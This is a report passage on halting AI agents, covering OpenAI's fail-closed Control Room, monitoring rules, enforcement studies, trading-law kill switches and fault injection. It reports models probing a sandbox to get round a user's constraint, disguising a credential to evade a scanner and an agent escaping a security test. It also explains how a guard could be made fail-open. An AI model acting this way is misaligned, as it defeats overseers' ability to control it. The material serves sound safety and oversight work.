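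### How Control Room stops a job

An agent needs the model for every step. The software that runs the model and returns its output is called the inference engine, and Control Room makes each request to that engine depend on permission. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report based on OpenAI's description, gives the sequence:

1. Control Room tracks each job by an identifier.
2. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in the job. If it finds a possible problem, it raises an alert or pauses the job directly, depending on the risk.
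3. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of any job that has to stop.
4. When that job next requests output, the inference engine checks whether it is still authorised.
5. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the engine refuses, and the model generates nothing more.

A simplified engine could work like this:

```
def next_output(job_id, context):
    status = cache.get(job_id)        # None once the stored answer expires
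    if status is None:
        try:
            status = control_room.status(job_id)
            cache.store(job_id, status)
        except NoAnswer:
            status = "refused"
    if status != "authorised":
        raise JobStopped(job_id)
    return model.generate(context)
```

The cache causes the 35-second delay. Checking with Control Room on every request would slow a busy engine, so the engine stores each answer briefly. If it stores "authorised" just before a stop order arrives, the job can continue until that answer expires. If stop orders arrive at random times and the cache causes the whole delay, the average delay would be about half the maximum. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay and eventually wants jobs to stop immediately.

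Putting the check in the engine is a stronger design than putting it in the researchers' own programs. A laboratory has many programs for training, testing and processing data, written by different people. One author may forget the check, and another program may freeze before reaching it. An agent that can edit files might change the program it runs in. All of these programs need the engine, so one check there also covers a job whose own code is broken.

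If Control Room crashes, or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the engine refuses requests until the service is back. This design is called fail-closed. In the sketch above, the line after `except` implements it, and changing "refused" to "authorised" there would make the guard fail-open.

OpenAI says the system connects every research workload that uses a model, including agents used in training and evaluation. The fail-closed mechanism seems to cover fewer workloads so far. 凤凰网 reports that it applies to all research jobs on frontier models and that OpenAI is extending it to others. OpenAI's public services have a separate, more centralised architecture with its own procedures for taking a model offline.

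Control Room cuts off the model's output, but that doesn't necessarily stop everything the agent has started. A script that is already running may continue, as could have happened on Yue's computer, so the sandbox has to stop such processes separately. An agent can also do a great deal of damage in 35 seconds. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so only a check before the call could have prevented it.

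### Detection, decision and stopping

The time an agent has to do harm consists of three parts:

time to halt = detection + decision + stopping

Detection lasts from the breach to the alert, decision from the alert to the order to stop, and stopping from the order to the agent's last action. On 20 September, detection took about 12 minutes, and decision and stopping took the other 152. Deciding probably took most of that time, because ending a run by hand shouldn't take hours. Staff may have been expecting an automatic stop for part of it, which would have given them little reason to order another one until they noticed that the agent was still running.

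Control Room shortens only the last part. The table shows roughly when the September run would have ended under different arrangements, counting from the alert at 10:02.

| Decision | Stopping | End of run |
|---|---|---|
| As it happened | By hand | 12:34 |
| As slow as it was | Control Room | Shortly before 12:34 |
| 30 minutes | Control Room | 10:33 |
| Automatic | Control Room | 10:03 |

Stopping the agent faster would have made almost no difference without a faster decision to stop it. Even if that decision had been automatic, the agent would still have had 12 minutes before the alert, because nothing in Control Room speeds up detection.

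OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the company's safeguards from training to public release. One safeguard now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The rule against internet access is a good candidate for automatic enforcement because it is clear and a training run has no need to break it.

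But an automatic stop was supposed to happen in September too. A stop order needs the same kind of read-back check as a file move. Ordinary code could count the job's later requests and page somebody if the engine answers any of them more than 35 seconds after the order. Without such a check, a failed stop looks like a successful one to anyone who isn't watching the job.

### A rule with a 30-minute limit

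OpenAI already had a rule against slow decisions, set out in its August post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The post describes stricter monitoring of training and evaluation runs in which the company's stronger models use tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the order of events. The whole system uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

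When the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive, they are "expected to pause the activity".

The best feature of this rule is that a confusing alert leads to a pause by default. Staff don't have to agree on what the agent was doing, or find the right log, before they stop it. Under many other procedures, a run continues until somebody proves that it is dangerous, so the agent keeps working while people argue about the alert.

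However, the rule relies on people to carry it out, and a month later the September run went on for about five times the limit. A timer could enforce the rule by starting when the page goes out and triggering a halt after 30 minutes, unless somebody had recorded why the alert was false. If everyone paged assumed that a colleague was dealing with it, the worst result would be an unnecessary pause.

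Half an hour is still a long time, and OpenAI also aims to issue each alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity. With the stopping time, the two limits add up to just over an hour, not counting any time before the monitoring detects the activity. That delay may be tolerable for a training run in a well-sealed sandbox, but it would be far too slow for an agent with a key to a production database.

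A deadline can also push people to dismiss a real alert as false. The research team helps make that judgment, and it wants its run to finish. "Conclusively" is a high standard, but a tired engineer with four minutes left may not apply it strictly. OpenAI gives no figures for how many top-priority alerts turned out to be false, so it is hard to tell how much pressure the rule creates.

### Pausing first and asking afterwards

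A month before the 30-minute rule, OpenAI had described a monitor that pauses the agent before anyone has made a decision. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains what went wrong during internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one session, the user had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the benchmark's instructions called for a submission to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour looking for a way around its sandbox, then followed the benchmark's instructions. In another session, it disguised a credential so that a scanner would not recognise it.

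A check on individual actions can easily miss behaviour like this, because each step may look acceptable by itself. The new monitor therefore reviews the session as a whole for signs that the agent is getting around a user's constraint or a security boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and may let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

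Because the agent pauses first, the user can take all afternoon to decide, and the agent does nothing in the meantime. A false alarm delays the job, but this matters less if the job was going to run for days anyway.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company rated the ones they missed as low severity. One of these was a command to kill every process on the machine that the model had permission to kill. It had no effect only because it timed out, so the low rating seems partly due to luck. The company doesn't say how many actions the monitor caught or missed.

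The first version deliberately erred towards interrupting people, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt less. OpenAI says this did not weaken the safeguards, but that needs testing after each adjustment, since a monitor that pauses fewer sessions may also miss more breaches. Letting the user decide whether to resume is another weakness, because the user normally wants the job finished. Claude Code's users approved nearly all the permission prompts they saw. Pauses may get more attention because they are rarer, but a company that relies on them should measure how often users resume a session that had gone wrong.

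### Flags that advise and flags that end the run

Many agents already have an internal reviewer that can criticise a plan but not stop it. Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, calls this an "enforcement gap" and measures how much changes when a warning ends the run.

The agents in the study worked in a loop. The model drafted a plan, reviewed it, and could flag a step as unsafe. Wang inserted one malicious step into the plan and put it back after each revision. When the model flagged a step, the controller logged the flag and carried on in the advisory condition, but ended the run in the enforcement condition. Both conditions used the same reviewer and attack. Two language models judged whether the attacker's goal had been achieved.

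| Test | Attack success when flags advise | When flags end the run |
|---|---|---|
| Five commercial models, 50 tasks | 26.4% to 58.0% | 0% to 2.0% |
| Pooled control set, including open models | 48.3% | 10.8% |
| Larger set of 200 tasks | 58.0% | 5.3% |
| AgentDojo, an independent benchmark | 56.2% | 15.4% |

The effect is large on every set of tasks, and it took only one change to the control flow. Wang's explanation for it uses two probabilities. The reviewer flags a malicious step with probability p_d, and the controller then halts with probability p_e. Wang argues that the attack success rate must be at least

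1 − p_d × p_e

If flags never halt anything, p_e is 0, and the formula predicts that every attack succeeds. Wang treats the 48.3 per cent as confirmation of this, but it is nowhere near 100. With enforcement on, the formula puts the minimum at 29 per cent, and the measured rate of 10.8 per cent is well below that. The formula evidently leaves out attacks that fail without any help from a guard, for instance because the model never carries out the planted step. A simple repair is to multiply by a, the success rate without enforcement:

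attack success = a × (1 − p_d × p_e)

With a = 0.483 and a final rate of 0.108, p_d × p_e is about 0.78, so ending the run on a flag stopped roughly 78 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Wang's main point still holds after the correction, because a better reviewer has no effect when p_e is 0. The September run came close to that situation for two and a half hours, when the halt failed even though the monitor had worked.

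The study is less informative about agents that break a rule by mistake. Its attacker had unusual access and could write directly into the agent's plan. When Wang put the malicious instruction in a tool's output instead, the attack succeeded only 1.8 per cent of the time with advisory flags and 0.9 per cent with binding ones. Wang also claims that no deployed framework implements the proposed requirements for enforcement. That may be true of the requirements as a package, but Claude Code's classifier already blocks the actions it flags, so binding flags are not new.

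Ending the run doesn't help either if the reviewer misses the problem. Wang tested ten open models as reviewers and found that the strongest planner, with 70 billion parameters, was the worst at spotting harmful steps, so a team can't assume its most capable model will also be its best reviewer.

False halts were rare. On 50 harmless tasks, four of the five commercial models halted once each, which is 4 false halts in 250 runs, or 1.6 per cent. But the risk grows with the length of the job. If a run were as long as 50 of these tasks, each with an independent 1.6 per cent risk, the chance of at least one false halt would be 1 − 0.984⁵⁰, or about 55 per cent. That is a reason to pause long jobs, as OpenAI's session monitor does, instead of ending them.

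The most awkward result came from xAI's Grok-4.3. With binding flags, attacks on it never succeeded in the 50-task set but succeeded 31.7 per cent of the time in the larger one. Wang attributes this to flags that the controller could not parse. The controller didn't recognise the reviewer's verdict as an order to stop, so the run continued. Wang trained a separate controller to interpret vague or malformed verdicts. Treating any unreadable verdict as a flag would be simpler, but a reviewer that often writes unclear verdicts would then halt a lot of harmless work.

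### Should a broken guard block the work?

A guard can fail by returning an unreadable verdict, crashing, losing its connection or taking too long to answer. The designer has to decide in advance whether the agent may continue when this happens, based on how much harm would come from wrongly stopping it or wrongly letting it continue.

Suppose an hour of stopped work costs C. In an hour without the guard, the agent commits on average λ breaches that the guard would have prevented, each costing H. Failing closed costs C for every hour the guard is down, and failing open costs λH. Failing closed is therefore cheaper when

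λH > C

If stopping work for an hour costs $2,000 and a breach would happen once in 1,000 hours, failing closed is right when an average breach costs more than $2 million. Losing the only copy of a company's database could cost that much. An excessive refund of $140 costs far less, so a shop might sensibly let small refunds continue while the guard is down and check them afterwards.

A guard that breaks more often makes both choices worse, but it doesn't change which one is better.

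The calculation assumes that breaches are no more likely while the guard is down. This assumption fails if an attacker, or the agent itself, can cause the outage. With a fail-open guard, anyone who wants to get past it has a reason to crash it. Under OpenAI's design, an agent would gain nothing by disabling Control Room, because it would lose access to the model.

The main objection to failing closed is that it reduces availability. A central guard that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and every job that depends on it stops. Engineers normally try to avoid such single points of failure. Stan reports that experts have related doubts about shutting down large models, because the models run across data centres built so that no single failure stops them, and a company may not control all of those centres.

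Researchers can tolerate losing nine hours a year, because they can save a training run's progress as it goes and resume later. A halt is harder to tolerate in a public service, because it also stops whatever customers have built on the service, and some of them may be doing urgent work. Having spares for the guard could reduce the problem, but Ariane 5 showed that a spare running the same software may fail at the same moment.

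Frequent false halts can also undermine the guard, because people who lose a day's work to a mistaken alarm start looking for ways to avoid the next one. Many Claude Code users responded to constant prompts by skipping the checks or approving commands in advance. A guard designed to fail closed may then protect very little, because its users have routed most of the work around it.

Stopping an agent can also do harm. Cutting off its output during a transfer, after it has debited one account but before it has credited the other, leaves a wrong balance that the model can no longer correct. Ordinary code has to complete or reverse the transfer, and somebody has to write that code before the agent starts work.

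So "stop" is an incomplete instruction unless the designer has defined a safe state. For a training run, this might be a saved copy of the model with all tools disconnected. For the transfer, it means recording both entries or neither. In November 2026, faulty dosing equipment put too much chlorine into a German hotel's pool, and guests were injured after the warning failed to reach an email inbox. *Chlorine Does Not Wait for Outlook* (Howard, 2026) argues that detecting a danger is only part of protecting people from it. A pump that shuts off when the reading is too high, or when the sensor stops responding, protects swimmers even if no email arrives. But a safe state may have a time limit. Someone still has to attend to the pump, because a pool can't go without chlorine for long.

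In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. That documentation would be a sensible place to record the safe state, who may order a halt, and how long each part of the halt may take. The next section covers industries where the law requires companies to be able to stop an automated system.

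A harness can make different choices for different actions. While the guard is down, the harness could let the agent read files and draft proposals but refuse to run anything that changes data. It could also allow a transaction already in progress to finish and block the next one. The agent then does less useful work for an hour or two, but the engineers can repair the guard without having to repair a database too.

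## Knight Capital and the law on stopping automated trading

On 1 August 2012, a program at the US stockbroker Knight Capital spent about 45 minutes buying and selling shares that no customer had asked for. Knight lost more than $460 million. The program did not use a language model, but unlike the agent incidents, the case has an official account of which warnings went out, who received them and what the recipients did next.

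That account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to pay $12 million. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under a rule on automated access to markets.

### One server out of eight

Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. In July 2012 Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. Knight meant the code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Each order for the new programme carried a flag, a yes-or-no marker that had once switched on Power Peg and would now switch on the new code.

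The router ran on eight servers. A technician copied the new code to seven of them and missed the eighth, where the flag still started Power Peg. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed the omission.

Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that count to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router sent child orders for 100 shares each, the original version would have stopped after ten child orders. The version on the eighth server had no working count, so it kept sending them. It produced over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 for each order.

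Another part of Knight's system detected that the orders were complete but didn't send this information to the router. The SEC also points out that Knight had no control to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control is an invariant check, which here requires that the shares sent for an order never exceed the shares the customer wanted. In the example, the check would have failed on the eleventh child order.

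### 97 emails and a $2 million limit

Knight had a warning almost an hour and a half before the market opened. From 8:01, some customers' orders for early trading caused an internal system to email a group of Knight's staff. The emails named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled", and the system had sent 97 of them by 9:30.

Nobody acted on the emails. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The wording may not have helped, since "disabled" could suggest that the old function was safely off. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses if it had made the emails part of its monitoring. That seems right, but the finding leaves out how many similar emails the group received on an ordinary morning, which would show how hard these were to pick out.

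After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the system couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, so whoever was watching had to know it already. The screen also raised no alarms, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

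If the $2 million limit had been connected, it would have stopped the router almost immediately. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning, $6.65 billion in all. Spread evenly over 45 minutes, that is about $2.5 million a second, so the router would have passed the limit in its first second. A limit that low might have stopped trading on normal days too, because the account held positions from several sources. But at the same average rate, even a $200 million limit would have halted the router in about 80 seconds.

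### Removing the code that worked

Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Power Peg was still on those servers, so incoming orders carrying the flag started it there too, and the fault spread from one server to all eight.

Going back to the previous version is usually sensible, because the latest change is the most likely cause. Here it restored the old program while orders still carried the flag. That program had been harmless before the update because no orders carried the flag then. The same could happen if a team returns an agent to last week's prompt while the agent's queue is full of tasks written for the new prompt.

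Disconnecting the router first would have been safer. Customers' orders would have had to wait or go through another broker, but Knight would have stopped adding to its losses while it looked for the cause. The SEC found that the technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

### Gates, alarms and halts in trading law

Knight was already legally required to have controls that block certain orders. In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers that trade directly on an exchange to have such controls. The controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look wrong because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

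In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating that the firm had "processes" to comply. He didn't notice that it failed to state that the firm's controls actually complied. The compliance reviews behind the certificate had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

The EU's rules are more specific. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires several checks on every order: a permitted price range, a maximum value, a maximum volume and a limit on the number of messages a firm sends to the exchange. The message limit probably would have caught Knight's error, but the other three might not have, because its average trade was only about 100 shares.

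Another EU control fits Knight's case even better. Firms must count how many times an algorithm repeats a strategy, and after a set number the trading system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This is both a gate and an automatic halt, and it works without anyone having to find out what has gone wrong. An agent's harness could likewise stop after a set number of deletions or refunds until a named person restarts it.

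The regulation requires alarms within five seconds of the event. That deadline alone wouldn't have helped Knight, whose emails also went out in real time. More usefully, the regulation requires monitoring by both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a separate risk team that doesn't report to that trader and can challenge them. Firms must also test that the people with authority can reach each other in an emergency. OpenAI's 30-minute rule lacks the regulation's separation of roles, because the research team helps judge alerts about its own run.

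The "kill functionality" in the regulation lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its orders that have not yet traded. It can't reverse completed trades, which caused Knight's losses, and a faulty router could send new orders straight after the cancellation. A separate article therefore requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm or the whole trading system without disrupting the market.

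### Whether the rules work

ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, reviewed firms' pre-trade controls in 2024. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had such controls but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". The briefing still treats the 2017 regulation as the current standard. No regulator seems to have published a count of the errors these controls have stopped, so the best evidence comes from cases where they partly failed.

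On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the amount into the field for the number of units, which created an order worth $444 billion. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what each control did.

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Pop-up with 711 warnings | The trader overrode every warning that allowed it |
| Hard blocks, which a trader can't override | Stopped $248 billion |
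| Second pop-up, showing the remaining total of $196 billion | The trader clicked "OK" |
| Further blocks in the trading system | Stopped about $7 billion |
| Automatic suspension during trading | Suspended orders worth $163 billion |
| Staff monitoring the trades | Escalated nothing before the trader cancelled |

The trader cancelled the rest of the order 14 minutes after placing it, but the bank had already sold $1.4 billion of shares. This amount was 24 times the intended order and 0.3 per cent of the mistaken one. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

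The gates stopped nearly all of the trade, and would have stopped all of it if the London desk had capped the total value of a group of orders, as the bank's New York desk had since 2013. The first pop-up did little to stop it. Only 18 of its lines were visible without scrolling, and according to the Bank of England's *Final Notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*, 65 of the 711 warnings were hard blocks, mixed in with 646 that the trader could click through. Claude Code's users might well have clicked through such a pop-up too.

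The alerts didn't lead to action. One desk received 284 alerts about the order and passed none of them on. Citigroup had set up an independent monitoring team in 2018 because the rules required one, but the team's software filtered out all except eight of the alerts. The team emailed the desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

ESMA's non-binding guidance now recommends requiring traders to do something active to dismiss a warning, such as re-entering the order's details, and alerting the monitoring staff when warnings are repeated. It adds that a trader shouldn't be able to get round a hard block by splitting an order into smaller ones, as an AI agent might split a refund.

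### What the AI laws leave open

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This is a good requirement because it covers the state the system is left in, a standard that Ariane 5's guidance units would not have met.

Under the 2024 text, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so companies need to check which date now applies to them. Many agents will fall outside the article whatever the date, since a coding agent that works on a company's own database isn't normally on the high-risk list. According to ESMA, AI used for trading isn't on the list either, although the list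 is reviewed every year. The trading rules apply to that AI instead.

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran have proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would cover companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took over $100 million of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop a model's output, cut off its users and shut it down. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying.

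Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had gone rogue during a security test (Rozen, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026). It is not law, but in late November Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, still wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass it by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

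The bill requires the company to confirm that it has carried out the order to stop, and the government must then verify this through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. The September halt at OpenAI had no such read-back check. But the bill leaves much of the rest open, as does Article 14.

| | EU trading regulation | AI Act, Article 14 | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
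| Limits to check before an action | Price, value, volume and number of messages | None | None |
| Time allowed for an alert | Five seconds | Not stated | Not stated; 15 days to report an incident to the government |
| Automatic halt | After a set number of repeats | Not required | Not required |
| Speed of a halt by a person | Immediate, for open orders | Not stated | "As soon as practicable" |
| Who must watch | The trader and a separate risk team | The staff responsible for oversight | Not stated |

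Some of this vagueness is reasonable. Every share order has a price and a size, so a regulator can require limits on both. But an agent might send an email, delete a folder or book a flight, and no common unit covers all three. Lawmakers may also not want to write numerical limits into law for a technology that changes every few months, and under the bill the department would fill in some details by rule.

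But several of the trading requirements don't depend on units. A law could require an alert within a set time, an automatic halt after repeated actions, a designated person to restart the system, and regular tests of whether that person can be reached. Leaving out the time limit matters most, because a company that took 35 minutes to stop a job could then argue that it had acted as soon as practicable. OpenAI built Control Room to stop a job within 35 seconds of a decision.

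The bill also has a gap around testing, because its definition of a serious incident excludes what happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The event that came just before the bill had started in a security test. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion ends once an agent gets out. It would be better to state this in the bill.

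### Who owns an alarm

Knight's emails went to a group, and each member of a group can assume that somebody else will deal with a problem, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The SEC's account doesn't show that this happened at Knight, where staff mostly weren't reading the emails, but there is now evidence that it happens among AI agents.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had agents write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set two goals: catch at least 95 per cent of cases, and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27 people. Even with perfect choices, the average cost would be

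(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to sacrifice one goal, and the study measured which. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

Teams of agents caught fewer sepsis cases than single agents did. The share caught was 59 percentage points lower with Mythos Preview, the most capable model, and 35 to 36 points lower with Opus 4.6 and 4.7. With the two weaker models, the gap was 5 points or less. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data. When they did find that it was missing patients, they were less likely to fix it, and some explained the problem away or left it to another agent.

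Srinivasan and colleagues then tried various changes to the team. Averaged over the five models, the main results were:

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the plain team | Share of the gain explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 points | 74% |
| One agent named as safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Written safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
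| Safety lead and specification | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers. The manager made it responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed it to change any file. This worked, but giving all eight programmers the same responsibility and permission was much less effective and didn't reliably close the gap. Having agents review each other's work or telling them to report concerns to the manager didn't reliably close it either.

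The percentages in the last column don't prove that testing caused the gain, because the researchers randomly assigned the arrangements but not whether an agent tested the program. The safety lead also helped far less on a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. On its own, it raised the safety score by only 1.5 points, compared with 8.5 when combined with the written specification. All the models came from one company, and the agents were building software, not responding to live alarms.

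Even so, the result supports the approach in the EU's trading rules, which give named roles the job of monitoring and the power to act. An agent's alarm should go to one person who is on duty and can stop the agent, and the agent should pause automatically if that person doesn't respond in time.

The name also has to stay correct when staff are away. At Citigroup, the desk that normally monitored the bank's own trades handed the job over at 8:48 that morning, because of staff leave, to a desk that mainly watched clients' orders. The trader placed the $444 billion order eight minutes after the handover.

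## Injecting faults to test whether failures are noticed

Knight Capital lost $460 million before it learned that nobody read its warning emails. A company can find this out less expensively by setting off the alarm on purpose and seeing who responds. Engineers call this fault injection, which means deliberately causing a failure to see how a system reacts. Chaos engineering applies it to systems that are already running.

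### Netflix's method

Chaos engineering grew out of Netflix's Simian Army, a set of programs that caused failures in the company's own live service (Gupta, *ReliabilityBench*, 2026). The best known, Chaos Monkey, switched off servers at random, so Netflix's engineers had to write software that would keep working if a server went down at any time.

*Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a short statement of the method last updated in 2019, describes four steps:

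1. Choose a measurable output that indicates normal behaviour, such as the share of requests that end in an error.
2. Predict that this output will stay the same in a control group and an experimental group.
3. Cause a realistic fault in the experimental group, such as a crashed server or a cut connection.
4. Look for a difference between the two groups.

The statement recommends running experiments on live traffic, because systems behave differently in a test environment, but it makes engineers responsible for containing the harm to customers. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, advises engineers to set a stop condition beforehand, which ends the experiment if a measurement crosses a threshold.

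A test of an agent's guards should measure what happens after a known breach, specifically whether the action stops and whether somebody hears about it. A shop's order numbers can look normal while its agent pays refunds that the rules forbid. The number of alerts is also a poor measure, because a week without any could mean either that the agent behaved or that the alarm is broken.

### Errors that the software had already signalled

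There is good evidence that error-handling code deserves this attention. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly chosen failures that users had reported in five systems for storing and processing data across many computers. The paper calls 48 of these catastrophic because all or most users lost their data or their normal access to the system.

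In 92 per cent of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected and signalled an earlier, non-fatal error, but the code that received the signal handled it incorrectly. In a quarter of the catastrophic failures, that code ignored the error or only logged it. For example, the database HBase once lost data while splitting a table that had grown too large. The file system returned an error after HBase had removed the record of the old section but before it had created the new ones. The error handler only logged "split failed".

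Other handlers shut down a whole cluster of machines because of a minor fault. One that contained little more than a programmer's note saying "TODO" brought down a cluster of 4,000 machines.

The log entries were less useful than they could have been because a typical failure produced 824 messages, even when the researchers reproduced it with as little activity as possible. Yuan and colleagues recommend starting from each error handler and writing a test that forces it to run. They estimate that simple tests of this kind would have exposed the fault in 58 per cent of the catastrophic failures. Their sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often error handlers work correctly. But the lesson still applies to agents. The code that pauses an agent and alerts a manager rarely runs, so a mistake in it can go unnoticed for months.

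### Messages with a part missing

Researchers have recently begun to inject faults into agents. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interfered with messages between agents in a team. The teams worked on 100 tasks, such as administering a website or repairing code. In a typical team, one agent collected evidence and passed it to a second, which checked it before a third made the final decision. The researchers' software dropped, delayed, corrupted or shortened a message, or replaced it with an old one. They ran each task with three models and three ways of organising the team.

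Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80 per cent ended in a failed task. Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the team carried on after the fault without rejecting the message or stopping, and failed later.

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence missing | 76.2% |
| Evidence corrupted | 26.3% |
| Old evidence delivered again | 10.0% |
| Request lost | 2.3% |
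| Evidence lost or too late | 0% |
| All faults | 20.7% |

The differences between the rows are more informative than the total, because the total depends on how often the researchers injected each fault, and about a third of the failures lacked the records needed to classify them. The differences make sense. An agent waiting for a message that never comes gets stuck, which the harness can detect, but an agent that receives a readable message with three fields missing may continue.

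However, "silent" here refers only to what appeared in the trace. A failure that wasn't silent left an immediate sign of trouble there, but that sign may not have reached a person. The study may also count some harmless runs as failures. In one silent case, the final answer was correct, and the run failed only because the task required evidence that had gone missing.

Tests with AgentChaos, a tool that injects 65 kinds of fault into the replies an agent gets from its language model, showed a similar pattern. Agents generally detected server errors and timeouts and tried again, but truncated replies looked valid and went unnoticed. Truncation reduced success the most, yet attempts to diagnose it afterwards were right only 4.3 per cent of the time. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) also found that language models were poor at identifying and locating injected faults from an agent's records.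 Relying on someone to work out the cause later from the logs is therefore risky.

A check for required fields catches many incomplete messages when they arrive. In a smaller experiment, Zhou and colleagues had the harness check the evidence and fetch it again if anything was missing or inconsistent. The success rate with incomplete evidence rose from 56 to 100 per cent. The repair worked only while the harness could still get a good copy.

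### Faults taken from 1,774 repositories

A test is more convincing if its faults resemble real ones. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) uses faults taken from programmers' reports. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for how agents call tools and how tools return results or errors.

The researchers collected 57,240 discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tools, and used a language model to classify the failures described in them. They then placed a program between agents and their tools to reproduce six kinds of failure in roughly the reported proportions. About 71 per cent were explicit errors, 19 per cent were wrong or malformed results, and 10 per cent were results that came late or never. Most faults were permanent, so a tool that failed once kept failing.

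Two models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, attempted 25 tasks in three harnesses. The researchers ran every combination three times each with faults, without faults, and without the program in between, for a total of 1,350 runs. A third model scored the results.

With faults injected, the average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, but the share of runs that finished fell only from about 98 to 93 per cent. An operator who monitored only whether the agents finished would have seen little sign that their work had become much worse.

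The larger model finished 91.1 per cent of the runs that had faults, and the smaller one finished 95.6 per cent, though chance could explain that gap. The larger model also didn't keep a larger share of its fault-free score. The paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is stronger than this evidence supports, because the two models belong to one family and scored about the same without faults, and the confidence interval is wide enough to include a substantial advantage for either.

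Iannillo and colleagues suggest several reasons why the larger model did no better. It met more faults per run (4.6 against 3.9), wrote longer outputs in the same limited context, and kept trying failed tools slightly longer. The first reason looks doubtful, because in runs with at least one fault, additional faults did not lower the score. A simpler explanation is that no amount of reasoning will make a permanently broken tool return the data. A capable model can recognise this and tell the user, but the agents tended to treat permanent faults as temporary and try again with slightly different arguments.

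### An agent that recovers may hide the fault

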